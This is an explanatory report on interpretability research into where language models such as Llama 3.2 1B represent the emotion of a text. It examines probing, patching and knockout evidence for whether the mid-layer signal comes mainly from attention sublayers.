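# Emotion in the middle layers of language models: is the signal carried by attention?

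## What happens inside a transformer layer, and how do researchers look for emotion there?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers of the same design. The model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called vectors, between input and prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these vectors, and the operations on them, to find out how a model produces its output.

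Several studies report that a model's representation of emotion forms in its middle layers. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, March 2026) suggests that this finding may mostly reflect one component of each layer, the attention sublayer, rather than the middle of the network as a whole. To judge that suggestion, readers need to know what a layer contains, which vectors researchers can extract from it, and what the usual tests measure.

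### What "emotion" means in these studies

In this report, an emotion is a label for the feeling that a text describes, or that a researcher asks the model to name or express in its writing. The experiments do not address whether a model feels anything.

An emotion label can belong to either of two tasks, recognition or expression. In recognition, the model names what the writer felt, so the expected answer for "My dog died last week" is "sadness". In expression, the model writes with a given feeling, so if a researcher asks for a reply in an angry voice, the label is anger, whatever the text describes. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish the two tasks. They study expression and observe that earlier work had probed recognition. A model could handle the two tasks in different places, so a layer number found for one may not hold for the other. Keeman's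 suggestion concerns recognition.

### One prompt, one layer

A model given the prompt "My dog died last week. Answer:" first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model that recurs in the emotion studies, has 16 layers and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and uses vectors of 3,584 numbers.

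The model predicts the emotion word from the vector at the last token, the colon, which is the answer position. Before the first layer, this vector holds nothing about the dog, since a colon in any other prompt would start with the same vector. By the last layer, it has to contain whatever the prediction depends on.

Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Attention brings in information from other tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel (32 of them in Llama 3.2 1B), and each head performs the same steps:

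- It computes a "query" from the vector at the colon, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every token up to and including the colon.
- It multiplies the query with each key, which gives one relevance score per token, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
- It takes the weighted sum of the values and maps the result back to a vector of full width.

If a head's weights at the colon were 0.7 on "died", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.1 spread across everything else, most of that head's contribution would come from "died". The attention output combines the contributions of all heads. A mask prevents each token from receiving information from later tokens, so "dog" gets nothing from "died", but the colon can get information from every word in the prompt.

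The feed-forward sublayer applies the same operation to each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (to 8,192 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B), applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result to the original width. At the colon, it might convert a combination of "death" and "pet" into something closer to the word "sadness", but it cannot fetch "died" from earlier in the sentence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly describes attention as primarily routing and combining information across positions, whereas feed-forward sublayers often transform features and retrieve stored facts. Anything the colon's vector holds about the dog therefore arrived through attention at some layer. Feed-forward sublayers may still have shaped much of that information, because they had already updated the vectors at "dog" and "died".

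### The layer equations

Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an addition. Let h_prev be the vector at the answer position as it enters a layer, a the attention output, m the feed-forward output, and h the vector that leaves the layer:

```
a = Attention(h_prev)
m = FeedForward(h_prev + a)
h = h_prev + a + m
```

The notation leaves out that attention also reads the h_prev vectors of all earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) gives the same equations, but its second line mistakenly includes the current layer's h in the feed-forward input. It should be the previous layer's h, because the current layer's has not yet been computed at that point.

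The running vector h is the residual stream. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives its content after layer L as a plain sum, in which h_0 is the token's starting vector:

```
h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + ... + (a_L + m_L)
```

According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the components of a standard transformer pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. Every sublayer reads from it and adds to it.

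The equations omit normalisation, which rescales the stream before each sublayer uses it. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that, for a fixed input, normalisation is approximately a linear map and a single scaling factor, so it reweights the contributions without mixing them. The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent of one another. The attention output of layer 10 depends on everything that layers 1 to 9 have added, so removing an early term would change many of the later ones.

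### Three places to take a reading

A researcher who wants to know where emotion appears can record a, m or h at each layer. Papers use several names for them.

| Vector | Names in the literature | Content at a given layer |
|---|---|---|
| a | attention output, MHSA, MHA | what this layer's attention sublayer adds |
| m | feed-forward output, FFN, MLP | what this layer's feed-forward sublayer adds |
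| h | residual stream, hidden state | the starting vector plus all additions so far |

Any claim about depth depends on whether h, a or m was measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction in the vector space corresponds to sadness, so that every vector has a sadness score along it. These scores add as the vectors do. The stream enters layer 9 with a score of 0.2, attention adds 1.5, feed-forward adds 0.3, and the stream leaves with 2.0. In layer 10 neither sublayer adds anything along this direction, so h still scores 2.0 and sadness is as easy to read from it as it was after layer 9. Readings of a and m would show the contribution at layer 9 and none at layer 10. A later layer can also subtract what an earlier one added, in which case a strong reading of a at the earlier layer has little bearing on the final answer.

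Some studies take a fourth reading, which is easy to confuse with the attention output a. Wang and colleagues record the stream right after attention adds its output, and again after the feed-forward network adds its own. The vectors they associate with attention are therefore h_prev + a, which include everything from earlier layers and behave like h rather than like a single addition.

### The texts: crowd-enVENT

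All of these measurements need texts with a known emotion. Tak and colleagues and Keeman both draw on crowd-enVENT, a dataset that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) collected between March and December 2021 for *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*. They asked English speakers on a crowdworking platform to recall an event from their lives and complete a sentence of the form "I felt anger when/because...". The dataset contains 6,600 descriptions by 2,379 people, averaging about 20 words each. (Tak and colleagues give the size as 6,800.) It covers twelve emotions and a "no emotion" category, with 275 texts each for guilt and shame and 550 for every other category. The writers also rated each event on 21 appraisals, or judgements about the event, such as how sudden or pleasant it was and who was responsible for it.

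The label records what the writer reported feeling, which a reader may not be able to infer from the text. Troiano and colleagues tested this by masking the emotion words in 1,200 of the texts and giving each text to five readers. The readers chose the writer's label about half the time and agreed with one another only slightly more often. The task is difficult partly because many texts convey the emotion through the event alone. The corpus paper contrasts "my dog passed away" with "the tyrant passed away". Both report a death, but the first suggests sadness and the second relief.

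Tak and colleagues use all 13 of the corpus's labels, while Keeman uses 80 texts, ten for each of eight emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme. One of the eight, anticipation, is not a crowd-enVENT label. Keeman also describes these texts as containing explicit emotion words, which is not true of the corpus in general, because the sentence-completion format reduced the need for writers to name the feeling. For example, Tak and colleagues quote "A housemate came at me with a knife", which is labelled as fear.

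### Probes, accuracy and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on vectors from inside the model while the model itself stays fixed. For a vector x it computes

```
scores = W·x + b
```

with one score per emotion, and the highest score is its guess. Training sets the numbers in W and b. To look for emotion in the attention output of layer 9, for instance, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled texts through the model, saves a at the colon each time, trains the probe on most of these vectors and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for a, m and h at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B takes 48 probes and produces three curves of score against depth.

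Tak and colleagues report the accuracy of their probes, which is the share of test texts for which the probe predicts the labeled emotion. Guessing at random among the 13 labels would be right about 8% of the time.

Keeman reports AUROC instead. For sadness, this is the chance that a randomly chosen sad text receives a higher sadness score than a randomly chosen text with another label. Suppose two sad texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two texts with other labels score 0.7 and 0.2. The sad text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. With several emotions, researchers usually compute an AUROC for each emotion against the rest and average the results.

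AUROC compares different texts' scores on one emotion, while accuracy depends on which emotion scores highest within a single text. A probe can give every sad text a higher sadness score than any non-sad text and still label some sad texts "guilt", because their guilt scores are even higher. A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore mislabel a fair number of texts, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

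### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information about the emotion in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses that information. For example, the colon's vector may well contain the information that the text mentions an animal, even if the model would have answered "sadness" from the word "died" alone. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to claim from probing that a model uses a property, and they recommend treating probe results as hypotheses for causal tests. They also caution that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, since it may be in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

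In a causal test, the researcher changes a vector during a run and observes the effect on the answer. In activation patching, the replacement vector comes from a run on a different input. Suppose the model answers "joy" to "I won the race. Answer:". The researcher saves the attention output at the colon in layer 10 of that run, substitutes it for the corresponding vector in a run on the prompt about the dog, and lets the remaining layers compute as normal. If the model now answers "joy" for the dead dog, that attention output carried something the answer depends on.

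The technique became well known through work on factual recall, which another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses as its example. Researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle", then restored the original vectors one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

The choice of vector matters as much for patching as for probes. Patching a or m replaces a single addition, while patching h replaces everything accumulated up to that layer, so a late patch of h at the answer position is almost guaranteed to transfer the emotion.

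A knockout removes a vector instead of exchanging it. Tak and colleagues set the vector to zero or replace it with a random vector scaled to the same length, then count how often the model still gives the right emotion. If zeroing the attention output at layer 10 makes the model stop answering "sadness" for the dog prompt, the answer depended on that output.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues warn that they can introduce artefacts. A vector of zeros could plausibly do this, since it may put later layers in a state that no ordinary text produces. A knockout that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can hold the same information in many components at once, so the model may lose one copy of "sadness" and still answer correctly from another.

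## What did the study that placed emotion in the middle layers find?

In February 2025, Tak and colleagues reported that language models determine the emotion of a text in their middle layers. The study appeared that July in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its probes located emotion in those layers but did not favor either the attention or the MLP sublayer. Tak and colleagues argued for attention based on patching and knockout experiments, thirteen months before Keeman's suggestion.

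### Models, prompt and texts

The study covers ten instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests), two each from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. They have roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and between 16 and 42 layers. To save computing time, Tak and colleagues ran their most detailed tests only on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and most of the layer numbers they report come from it.

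The prompt asks for the inferred emotions in a series of contexts and gives two solved examples, "My first child was born" with the answer "joy" and "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness". The text from crowd-enVENT comes next, followed by "Answer:". The examples indicate that the reply should be a single emotion word.

When Llama 3.2 1B could reply with any word, it often gave one outside the corpus's 13 labels, such as "frustration" or "excitement". Tak and colleagues therefore compared only the model's scores for the 13 labels and took the highest as its answer. With this method, the models' answers matched the writers' labels for about 40% of the texts or more, compared with about half for human readers.

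For each model, the researchers then discarded every text that the model had labelled differently from the text's writer, because they wanted to study the process when the model could do the task. This left each model with its own set of at least 2,700 texts.

### Where probes could read the emotion

At each layer, Tak and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the attention output a, the feed-forward output m and the residual stream h. In all ten models, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes on h came close to their best accuracy by layer 10 of 16. That is 63% of the way through the network, so "middle" is a loose description.

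The three vectors gave similar results. The researchers found no clear distinction between m and h, whose accuracies rose together and peaked around the same depth. Accuracy on a also increased with depth, but in a more dispersed pattern. These curves alone give no reason to single out attention. If anything, the feed-forward outputs looked more like the residual stream than the attention outputs did, but this resemblance is weak evidence about which sublayer supplied the information.

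Tak and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B with a non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. It did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers, and both peaked around layer 10. The researchers conclude that the early signal is present but not in a linear form. This complicates the claim that emotion "forms" in the middle layers.

Suppose, for example, that an early vector contains one number for whether an event is good or bad and another for whether it happened. The outcome is pleasant if a good event happened or a bad one did not. A linear probe would fail because no weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right answer in all four cases, but a probe with a hidden layer could combine them correctly. A later layer of the model might also combine them and store the result as a single number, which a linear probe could read.

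Emotion is therefore about as easy to read linearly near layer 10, where the results level off, as it will get. Information about it reaches the answer position earlier, but the non-linear probe's success does not show that the model has already identified the emotion at those earlier layers, since the probe may be computing part of the answer.

Tak and colleagues also trained probes to predict the writers' appraisal ratings, such as how pleasant the event was. These too stopped improving after layer 10, again with no clear distinction between m and h. Emotion labels and appraisals are closely related, so this is not independent confirmation. But it raises the possibility that Llama 3.2 1B finishes gathering many kinds of information about the text, including emotion, at layer 10.

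### Patching with a window of five layers

For the patching tests, Tak and colleagues paired texts with different labels and copied vectors at the answer position from the source text to the target text. A patch succeeded only if the model switched to the source text's emotion. This measure is fairly strict, because switching to a similar emotion counted as a failure.

Each patch replaced vectors in five consecutive layers at once, and the researchers labelled the result by the layer at the centre. The outcome in Llama 3.2 1B depended on the vector:

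| Vector replaced | Where the emotion transferred |
|---|---|
| Attention output a | layers 9 to 11 |
| Feed-forward output m | a similar band, slightly later |
| Residual stream h | from about layer 10 to the end |

The other nine models showed the same pattern, with the successful patches of a and m in their own middle layers.

The researchers acknowledge that late patches of h were bound to succeed. The results for a and m are more informative. A late patch of a replaces only what the late attention sublayers add, and its failure suggests the answer no longer depends much on those additions.

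From this, Tak and colleagues hypothesise that the attention sublayers in a few consecutive layers gather emotional information from the other tokens and add it to the stream at the answer position, where the feed-forward sublayers that follow process it. The slight delay between the two bands fits this account, as do the researchers' maps of which tokens attention weights most heavily. But the two patches are not symmetrical, because when researchers replace an attention output, the feed-forward sublayer in the same layer computes its own output from the altered stream. The effect of a successful attention patch thus includes whatever the feed-forward sublayers do with the new information.

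### The effect of window size

The researchers also patched the attention outputs of Llama 3.2 1B with windows of one, three and five layers, using 200 pairs of texts. Wider windows transferred the emotion more often, and windows centred on layer 10 worked best at every width.

Patching one layer may not change the answer because attention in several layers adds to the same stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention in each of layers 9, 10 and 11 adds 1.0 to the sadness score for the target text and 1.0 to the joy score for the source text. Patching layer 10 alone leaves sadness ahead by 2.0 to 1.0, so the answer stays the same. Patching all three layers gives joy 3.0 and sadness 0. If the real contributions are spread out in this way, layer 10 may be the largest contributor but still not enough to change the answer by itself.

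A wide window also makes the location less precise. The patch labelled "layer 9" replaces the attention outputs of layers 7 to 11, and the one labelled "layer 11" replaces those of layers 9 to 13. All the successful windows share only layers 9, 10 and 11, which suggests that these layers matter, but their neighbours may also contribute. Tak and colleagues used five layers for every model because the transfer was harder in larger models and needed a wider window there. Five layers are 31% of Llama 3.2 1B but 12% of Gemma 2 9B, so the location is much less precise in the smaller model.

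For the residual stream h, using a window of layers only shifts the result. Each replacement of h at the answer position overwrites the previous one, and no later token could have used the earlier values, so replacing h in layers 8 to 12 has exactly the same effect as replacing it after layer 12. Patches of h therefore begin to work two layers deeper than the labeled layer, and the agreement with the probes, which level off near layer 10, is less exact than it looks.

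### Knockouts

Tak and colleagues ran their knockouts at the answer position, replacing values once with zeros and once with random vectors. They used only texts the model had labelled correctly, so accuracy before any knockout was 100%.

Zeroing the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs around layers 9 to 11 did the most damage in Llama 3.2 1B. In all ten models, removing attention outputs beyond a certain depth no longer affected the answer, and to some extent the same was true of feed-forward outputs. Knocking out h did damage at every depth, as expected, because it deletes the whole stream at that position.

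The attention and feed-forward sublayers differed most clearly at layer 10. Removing that layer's attention output caused a distinct drop in accuracy, while removing its feed-forward output had a much smaller effect. This held whether the researchers replaced the output with zeros or with random vectors. These replacements disturb the model in different ways, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Tak and colleagues infer that mid-layer attention matters more than the feed-forward sublayers for gathering information about emotion from previous tokens.

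That inference is reasonable for layer 10, but it does not extend to attention and feed-forward sublayers in general, since other feed-forward sublayers may make up for a missing one. The main knockouts also affect only the answer position, so whatever the feed-forward sublayers did earlier at "dog" and "died" stays intact, and attention can still carry it to the colon.

### How Tak and colleagues described the role of attention

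In the introduction, Tak and colleagues describe mid-layer attention sublayers as "responsible for shaping the LLM decision", and they make a similar statement about processing emotional content in the discussion. In the abstract, they write only that emotion representations are "functionally localized to specific regions in the model".

Tak (2025), the study's first author, describes the finding more cautiously in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)*, an essay for the university institute where the work took place. Tak refers to "a surprisingly narrow band of middle layers" and adds that emotion-relevant signals appear at specific points within it, such as after the attention sublayers. The study attributes the effect to attention in the middle layers, so it does not treat depth and attention as competing explanations.

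The evidence for attention is causal, so it is stronger than a difference between probe curves would be. But it depends on interventions that other researchers have had trouble repeating. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) report low success when patching attention or feed-forward outputs, even across five layers, in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*.

### The first-word control and other checks

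The prompt's format, with its two examples and one-word answer, could produce the same patching results for any question. To test this, Tak and colleagues kept the format but asked for the first word of each text, so the answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". In this task, the attention sublayers in the final layers mattered most, and the successful patches were less concentrated in one region.

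So not every answer to this kind of prompt relies on layers 9 to 11. But naming the first word only requires the model to copy a token from a known position, while naming an emotion requires it to interpret the whole text and choose a category. A closer control would have been another classification task, such as deciding whether the event happened at work or at home. Without one, we can't tell whether these layers are specific to emotion or are used to classify texts more broadly.

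The researchers also varied the prompt, using four templates, one of which lists the possible labels, and between one and twelve examples. The probing and patching results for Llama 3.2 1B remained consistent. The researchers applied the filter in these tests too, selecting the correctly labelled texts again for each prompt.

Tak and colleagues also tried to steer the model toward a chosen emotion by adding a direction to h, taken from the weights that the linear probe had learned for that emotion. Adding it in the early layers was ineffective, but adding it after layer 9 often produced the chosen emotion, especially at high strength. They suggest that later layers overwrite early changes.

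They did the same with appraisals. Making an event more "pleasant" at layer 9 led to more answers of "joy" and "pride", as psychological theory predicts. The effect was most plausible at layers 9 to 11 and weak near the end of the network. These experiments suggest that the middle layers matter, but they cannot distinguish attention from feed-forward contributions because they alter h.

### What keeping only correct answers does to the result

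Tak and colleagues give a full breakdown of the answers from Llama 3.2 1B, which shows how unevenly the filter affects the 13 labels:

| Writer's label | Texts | Kept | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 550 | 459 (83%) | fear |
| Fear | 550 | 406 (74%) | anger |
| Relief | 550 | 314 (57%) | fear |
| Pride | 550 | 306 (56%) | relief |
| Boredom | 550 | 295 (54%) | fear |
| Surprise | 550 | 280 (51%) | anger |
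| Guilt | 275 | 140 (51%) | anger |
| Joy | 550 | 188 (34%) | relief |
| Sadness | 550 | 162 (29%) | anger |
| Disgust | 550 | 134 (24%) | anger |
| Neutral | 550 | 27 (5%) | boredom |
| Trust | 550 | 23 (4%) | guilt |
| Shame | 275 | 6 (2%) | anger |

The filter keeps 2,740 of the 6,600 texts. Anger and fear account for 32% of the kept texts, while neutral, trust and shame together make up 2%, so for this model the study in practice covers ten of the 13 labels. The researchers acknowledge that some emotions have few examples left. A probe that always predicted "anger" would be right 17% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing among the 13 labels.

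The filter makes sense for the interventions because a patch is meant to transfer the source text's emotion, and it can hardly do that if the model gives the wrong emotion for that text.

For the probes, it creates an ambiguity. In every remaining text, the writer's label and the model's answer are the same word, so a probe trained to predict one is also trained to predict the other. At the end of the network, a linear probe could even reach 100% by construction. The model computes its score for an emotion word e from the final stream h as

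```
score(e) = u_e · (g * h) / size(h)
```

where u_e is a fixed vector for the word, g is a fixed set of scaling factors and size(h) is a positive number that is the same for all words. Dividing by size(h) does not change which word scores highest. A linear probe with the weights g * u_e would thus choose the model's own answer every time, and on these texts that answer is always correct.

The levelling-off near layer 10 is still a real finding, because a probe isn't guaranteed to be able to read the model's answer six layers before the end. It shows the layer at which the model's eventual answer becomes readable, which may or may not be the layer at which the emotion of the text does. Texts on which the model and the writer disagree could show whether the two layers differ, but the filter removes all of them. For example, Llama 3.2 1B labelled 283 "disgust" texts as "anger". If a probe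 at layer 10 still predicted "disgust" for these texts, it would be reading something other than the model's eventual answer.

Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same corpus and the same two-example prompt with six of the emotions, but kept all 550 texts for each emotion without filtering them. In Llama 3.2 1B, their probe on the residual stream predicted the writer's label for 33% of test texts after the first layer, 60% after the fourth and 78% after the ninth. Accuracy then stayed between 77% and 80% through the last layer. With the explicit emotion words masked, it levelled off at about 70%, again from the ninth layer. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain why the plateau starts at mid-depth in this model.

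The unfiltered probe also seems to recover more about the writer's emotion than the model's answer does. In Tak and colleagues' breakdown, the writer's label and the model's answer were both among these six emotions for 2,705 texts, and the two agreed in only 60% of them. The comparison is rough because the model chose among 13 labels and the probe among six, but it suggests that the residual stream at the answer position contains information about the writer's emotion that the model does not use when it chooses a word.

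## Where does the attention-dominant reading come from, and what does it claim?

Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* mainly examines whether language models respond to the emotional meaning of a text or only to its emotion words. When a probe reads "sadness" from a model processing "I was devastated by the loss", it may be detecting what happened to the writer or just the word "devastated". As a preliminary step, Keeman replicated part of Tak and colleagues' study. The suggestion about attention comes from this replication and is one sentence long.

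### Texts with and without emotion words

Keeman tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model. Tak and colleagues had also studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 9B.

The keyword-rich set consists of the 80 texts from crowd-enVENT. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion through the situation, without emotion words. There are four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics. Grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship, so a probe can't easily succeed by recognising one typical topic. Another 96 texts on the same topics are neutral.

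In *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), Keeman describes a larger collection that includes these vignettes, and prints a matched pair. In the emotional version, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he sees on the fund's statement that the balance has grown by four percent. The texts are almost equally long and mention the same people and many of the same objects.

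Keeman also ran an off-the-shelf emotion classifier on the larger collection. It picked the intended emotion for 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT. The readers in Troiano and colleagues' study were right only about half the time, though they had more labels to choose from and the emotion words were masked. Keeman's keyword-rich texts are therefore probably easier to classify than the corpus as a whole. Keeman acknowledges that no independent panel checked whether the vignettes convey the intended emotions to people.

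Keeman uses Tak and colleagues' two-example prompt and records the vectors at the colon. Leaving out the examples made almost no difference in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the only model on which Keeman tested this.

### Detecting emotion and telling emotions apart

Keeman trained one linear probe to separate the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts, and another to tell the eight emotions apart. The table gives the results for the residual stream.

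| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer where AUROC levels off | Eight emotions, vignettes: best AUROC | Eight emotions, keyword-rich: best AUROC | Peak layer, keyword-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 11 |
| Llama 1B base | 6 of 16 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 12 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 3 of 32 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 32 |
| Llama 8B base | 4 of 32 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 18 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 4 of 42 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 22 |
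| Gemma 9B base | 5 of 42 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 33 |

In every model, the emotional-or-neutral probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.999, and it did so in the first 9% to 38% of the layers. The eight-emotion probe peaked later. It also did worse without emotion words, especially in the smallest models. (Keeman gives its chance level as 12.5%, but that is the figure for accuracy, not AUROC.)

Keeman concludes from this that the models have two separable mechanisms: "affect reception", which detects emotional content, and "emotion categorization", which identifies the emotion. Early detection is only weak evidence for this, because separating two classes is easier than separating eight. Keeman agrees that detection is the simpler computation and should appear first. A single process that becomes more precise with depth could produce the same pattern.

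Keeman ruled out the possibility that the probe simply responds to vivid writing. It classified none of 24 detailed but neutral descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and cave formations as emotional. But these texts, like the matched neutral ones, leave out anything that matters personally to someone. The probe may be responding to high stakes, which are hard to separate from emotion in short stories of this kind.

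The causal evidence for two mechanisms is hard to interpret. Keeman copied the residual stream from keyword-rich texts into runs on vignettes with a different emotion and reports success in all 17 pairs. According to Keeman, the patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model identify the vignette's own emotion. But Keeman defines success as a shift toward the source text's emotion, so by that definition the patch transferred a specific emotion.

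### The sentence about attention

Before turning to the vignettes, Keeman checked that emotion was readable from the keyword-rich texts. For each layer, Keeman trained probes to distinguish eight emotions using the attention output a, the feed-forward output m and the residual stream h. In each of five rounds, Keeman trained the probes on 64 of the 80 texts and tested them on the other 16, so that every text was used for testing once.

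The best AUROC was at least 0.998 for all three vectors in all six models. Attention probes peaked at a normalised depth of 0.43 to 0.75, and feed-forward probes at 0.43 to 0.97. In a model with 32 layers, these ranges correspond to roughly layers 14 to 24 for attention and 14 to 31 for feed-forward. Keeman infers that Tak and colleagues' mid-layer finding "may reflect a MHSA-dominant signal rather than a uniform mid-layer phenomenon", where MHSA is the attention sublayer.

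Keeman writes "may" and does not go on to defend the idea, which does not appear in the abstract, the list of contributions or the conclusion. Keeman comes closest to repeating it in a figure caption, which suggests that attention consolidates emotional information before the feed-forward sublayers process it, but this claim is about order and does not mention dominance. Keeman leaves out the attention claim when restating the paper's findings in *AIPsy-Affect*, and the summary published by Keido Labs, Keeman's research lab, omits it too. Both present the separation of detection from categorisation as the result.

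The attention range also lies entirely inside the feed-forward range. Each range covers six models and starts at 0.43, so in at least one model the feed-forward probe peaked at 0.43. No attention probe peaked earlier than that, so attention did not peak first in that model. The ranges would even allow feed-forward to peak first in five of the six models, if it peaked at 0.97 in the sixth. Keeman describes the feed-forward peaks as later, so attention probably peaks first in most models, but the ranges do not show in how many. Nearly all the best scores are close to 1, so it is also unclear how much the exact peak layers mean.

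Tak and colleagues' finding was largely about the residual stream, h, and the depths at which h peaks create another difficulty. If the signal in h came mainly from attention, one might expect the two to peak at similar depths. In Keeman's results, h peaks anywhere from 52% of the way through the network to the last layer. Two of the six peaks, at layer 33 of 42 in the base Gemma and layer 32 of 32 in the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, are deeper than any attention peak. The peaks of h therefore do not support the suggestion that its signal comes mainly from attention, but they do not refute it either, because the stream keeps what attention added earlier and its highest score can come much later.

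Finally, these ranges come from the keyword-rich texts, so they do not show whether attention also tends to peak first when a text never names the feeling, the case Keeman's paper is mainly about.

### Four possible meanings of "attention-dominant"

Keeman does not define "MHSA-dominant". The phrase could mean any of four things, and each would need different evidence.

| Meaning | Claim | Evidence needed |
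|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Emotion becomes readable from attention outputs at an earlier layer | Onset or peak layers for a and m, compared within each model |
| Easier to read | Probes do better on attention outputs | Scores for a and m at the same layers, on texts hard enough to leave room for a difference |
| Larger | Attention adds more of the emotion-related change in the residual stream | A breakdown of that change by sublayer |
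| Causally more important | The answer depends more on attention outputs | Patching or knockout of a and m over the same number of layers |

Keeman's inference relies only on attention being earlier. This is interesting only if it means earlier layers, because within a layer attention always runs before the feed-forward sublayer, whatever the text is about. Keeman's caption blurs this distinction by describing "a temporal dissociation within the standard transformer sublayer sequence". The order within a layer does not explain why the feed-forward probe peaks at 0.97 of the network's depth, many layers after any of the attention peaks.

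Attention is easier to read only if its probes score higher at the same depth. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports such an advantage for a different property, whether a model is about to copy earlier text. The researchers trained probes on vectors taken after the attention sublayer and after the feed-forward sublayer of every layer. The probes after attention consistently did better, and the signal was strongest at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeman's best scores for emotion are all between 0.998 and 1, too close together to show such an advantage. Tak and colleagues used harder texts and did not find one.

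Whether attention's contribution is larger is a question about addition. Let w be a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to sadness, such as the weights of a sadness probe trained on h after layer L. The stream is a sum, so its sadness score splits exactly into parts:

```
w·h_L = w·h_0 + (w·a_1 + ... + w·a_L) + (w·m_1 + ... + w·m_L)
```

A researcher could test the claim by comparing a sad text with a neutral one in the same prompt. The starting vector h_0 at the colon is the same for both, so any difference in the score comes from the two brackets. In an invented example, the sad text scores 3.0 higher, with 2.2 of the difference coming from the attention bracket and 0.8 from the feed-forward bracket, so attention contributes more.

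Peak layers do not measure how much each sublayer adds to the stream. If attention added 0.3 at layer 8 and the feed-forward sublayer added 2.5 at layer 12, attention would peak first but supply only about a tenth of the total. AUROC does not measure this amount either, because it depends only on how a probe orders the texts.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents a more detailed way to trace a probe's score to its sources. The method replaces each feed-forward sublayer with a transcoder, which approximates the sublayer's output as a sum of relatively few active features. Researchers can then see which features and paths through the model raise the score for a particular prompt. Keeman reports neither this kind of analysis nor the simpler breakdown by sublayer.

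To show that a component is causally important, researchers have to intervene on it. Tak and colleagues did so with their patches and knockouts. Wang and colleagues also measured each sublayer's causal influence on the model's final emotion representation, but for emotion expression rather than recognition. Keeman ran knockouts too, and in the larger models they tend to show a larger effect for feed-forward sublayers, but Keeman did not use them to support the sentence about attention.

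Two studies of simpler tasks show why reading a quantity with a probe can't replace a causal test. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied networks trained to find a particular digit of a number written in a given base. Probes could read the intermediate quantities of a plausible step-by-step method from the trained networks. But probes could also read those quantities, to a substantial degree, from the same networks rebuilt as they were before training.

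*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models that match opening and closing brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to attend to the matching opener. The models did so almost perfectly on all three sets of test sequences, but probes for nesting depth became less accurate on some of those sets. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether the attention step still worked.

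### What "uniform" would have to mean

Keeman contrasts an attention-dominant signal with "a uniform mid-layer phenomenon", but the two are alternatives only on one reading of "uniform".

If "uniform" means that every model represents emotion at the same relative depth, there is no conflict, because attention could supply the whole signal at 60% of the depth in all six models. There is also no conflict if it means that the signal is spread evenly over several middle layers, because attention could supply it in each of them.

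The contrast works only if "uniform" means that both sublayers carry the signal in the same middle layers. Probes on a and m would then peak at about the same layer in each model. If the signal were specific to attention, probes on a would peak in the middle and probes on m elsewhere. Keeman's ranges suggest that the pattern may differ between models. A feed-forward peak at 0.97 is clearly outside the middle, but one at 0.43 is as close to the middle as the earliest attention peak.

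This version of "uniform" also differs slightly from what Tak and colleagues proposed. They located both sublayers' effects in similar middle layers but still gave attention the leading role. An early attention peak would fit their account well.

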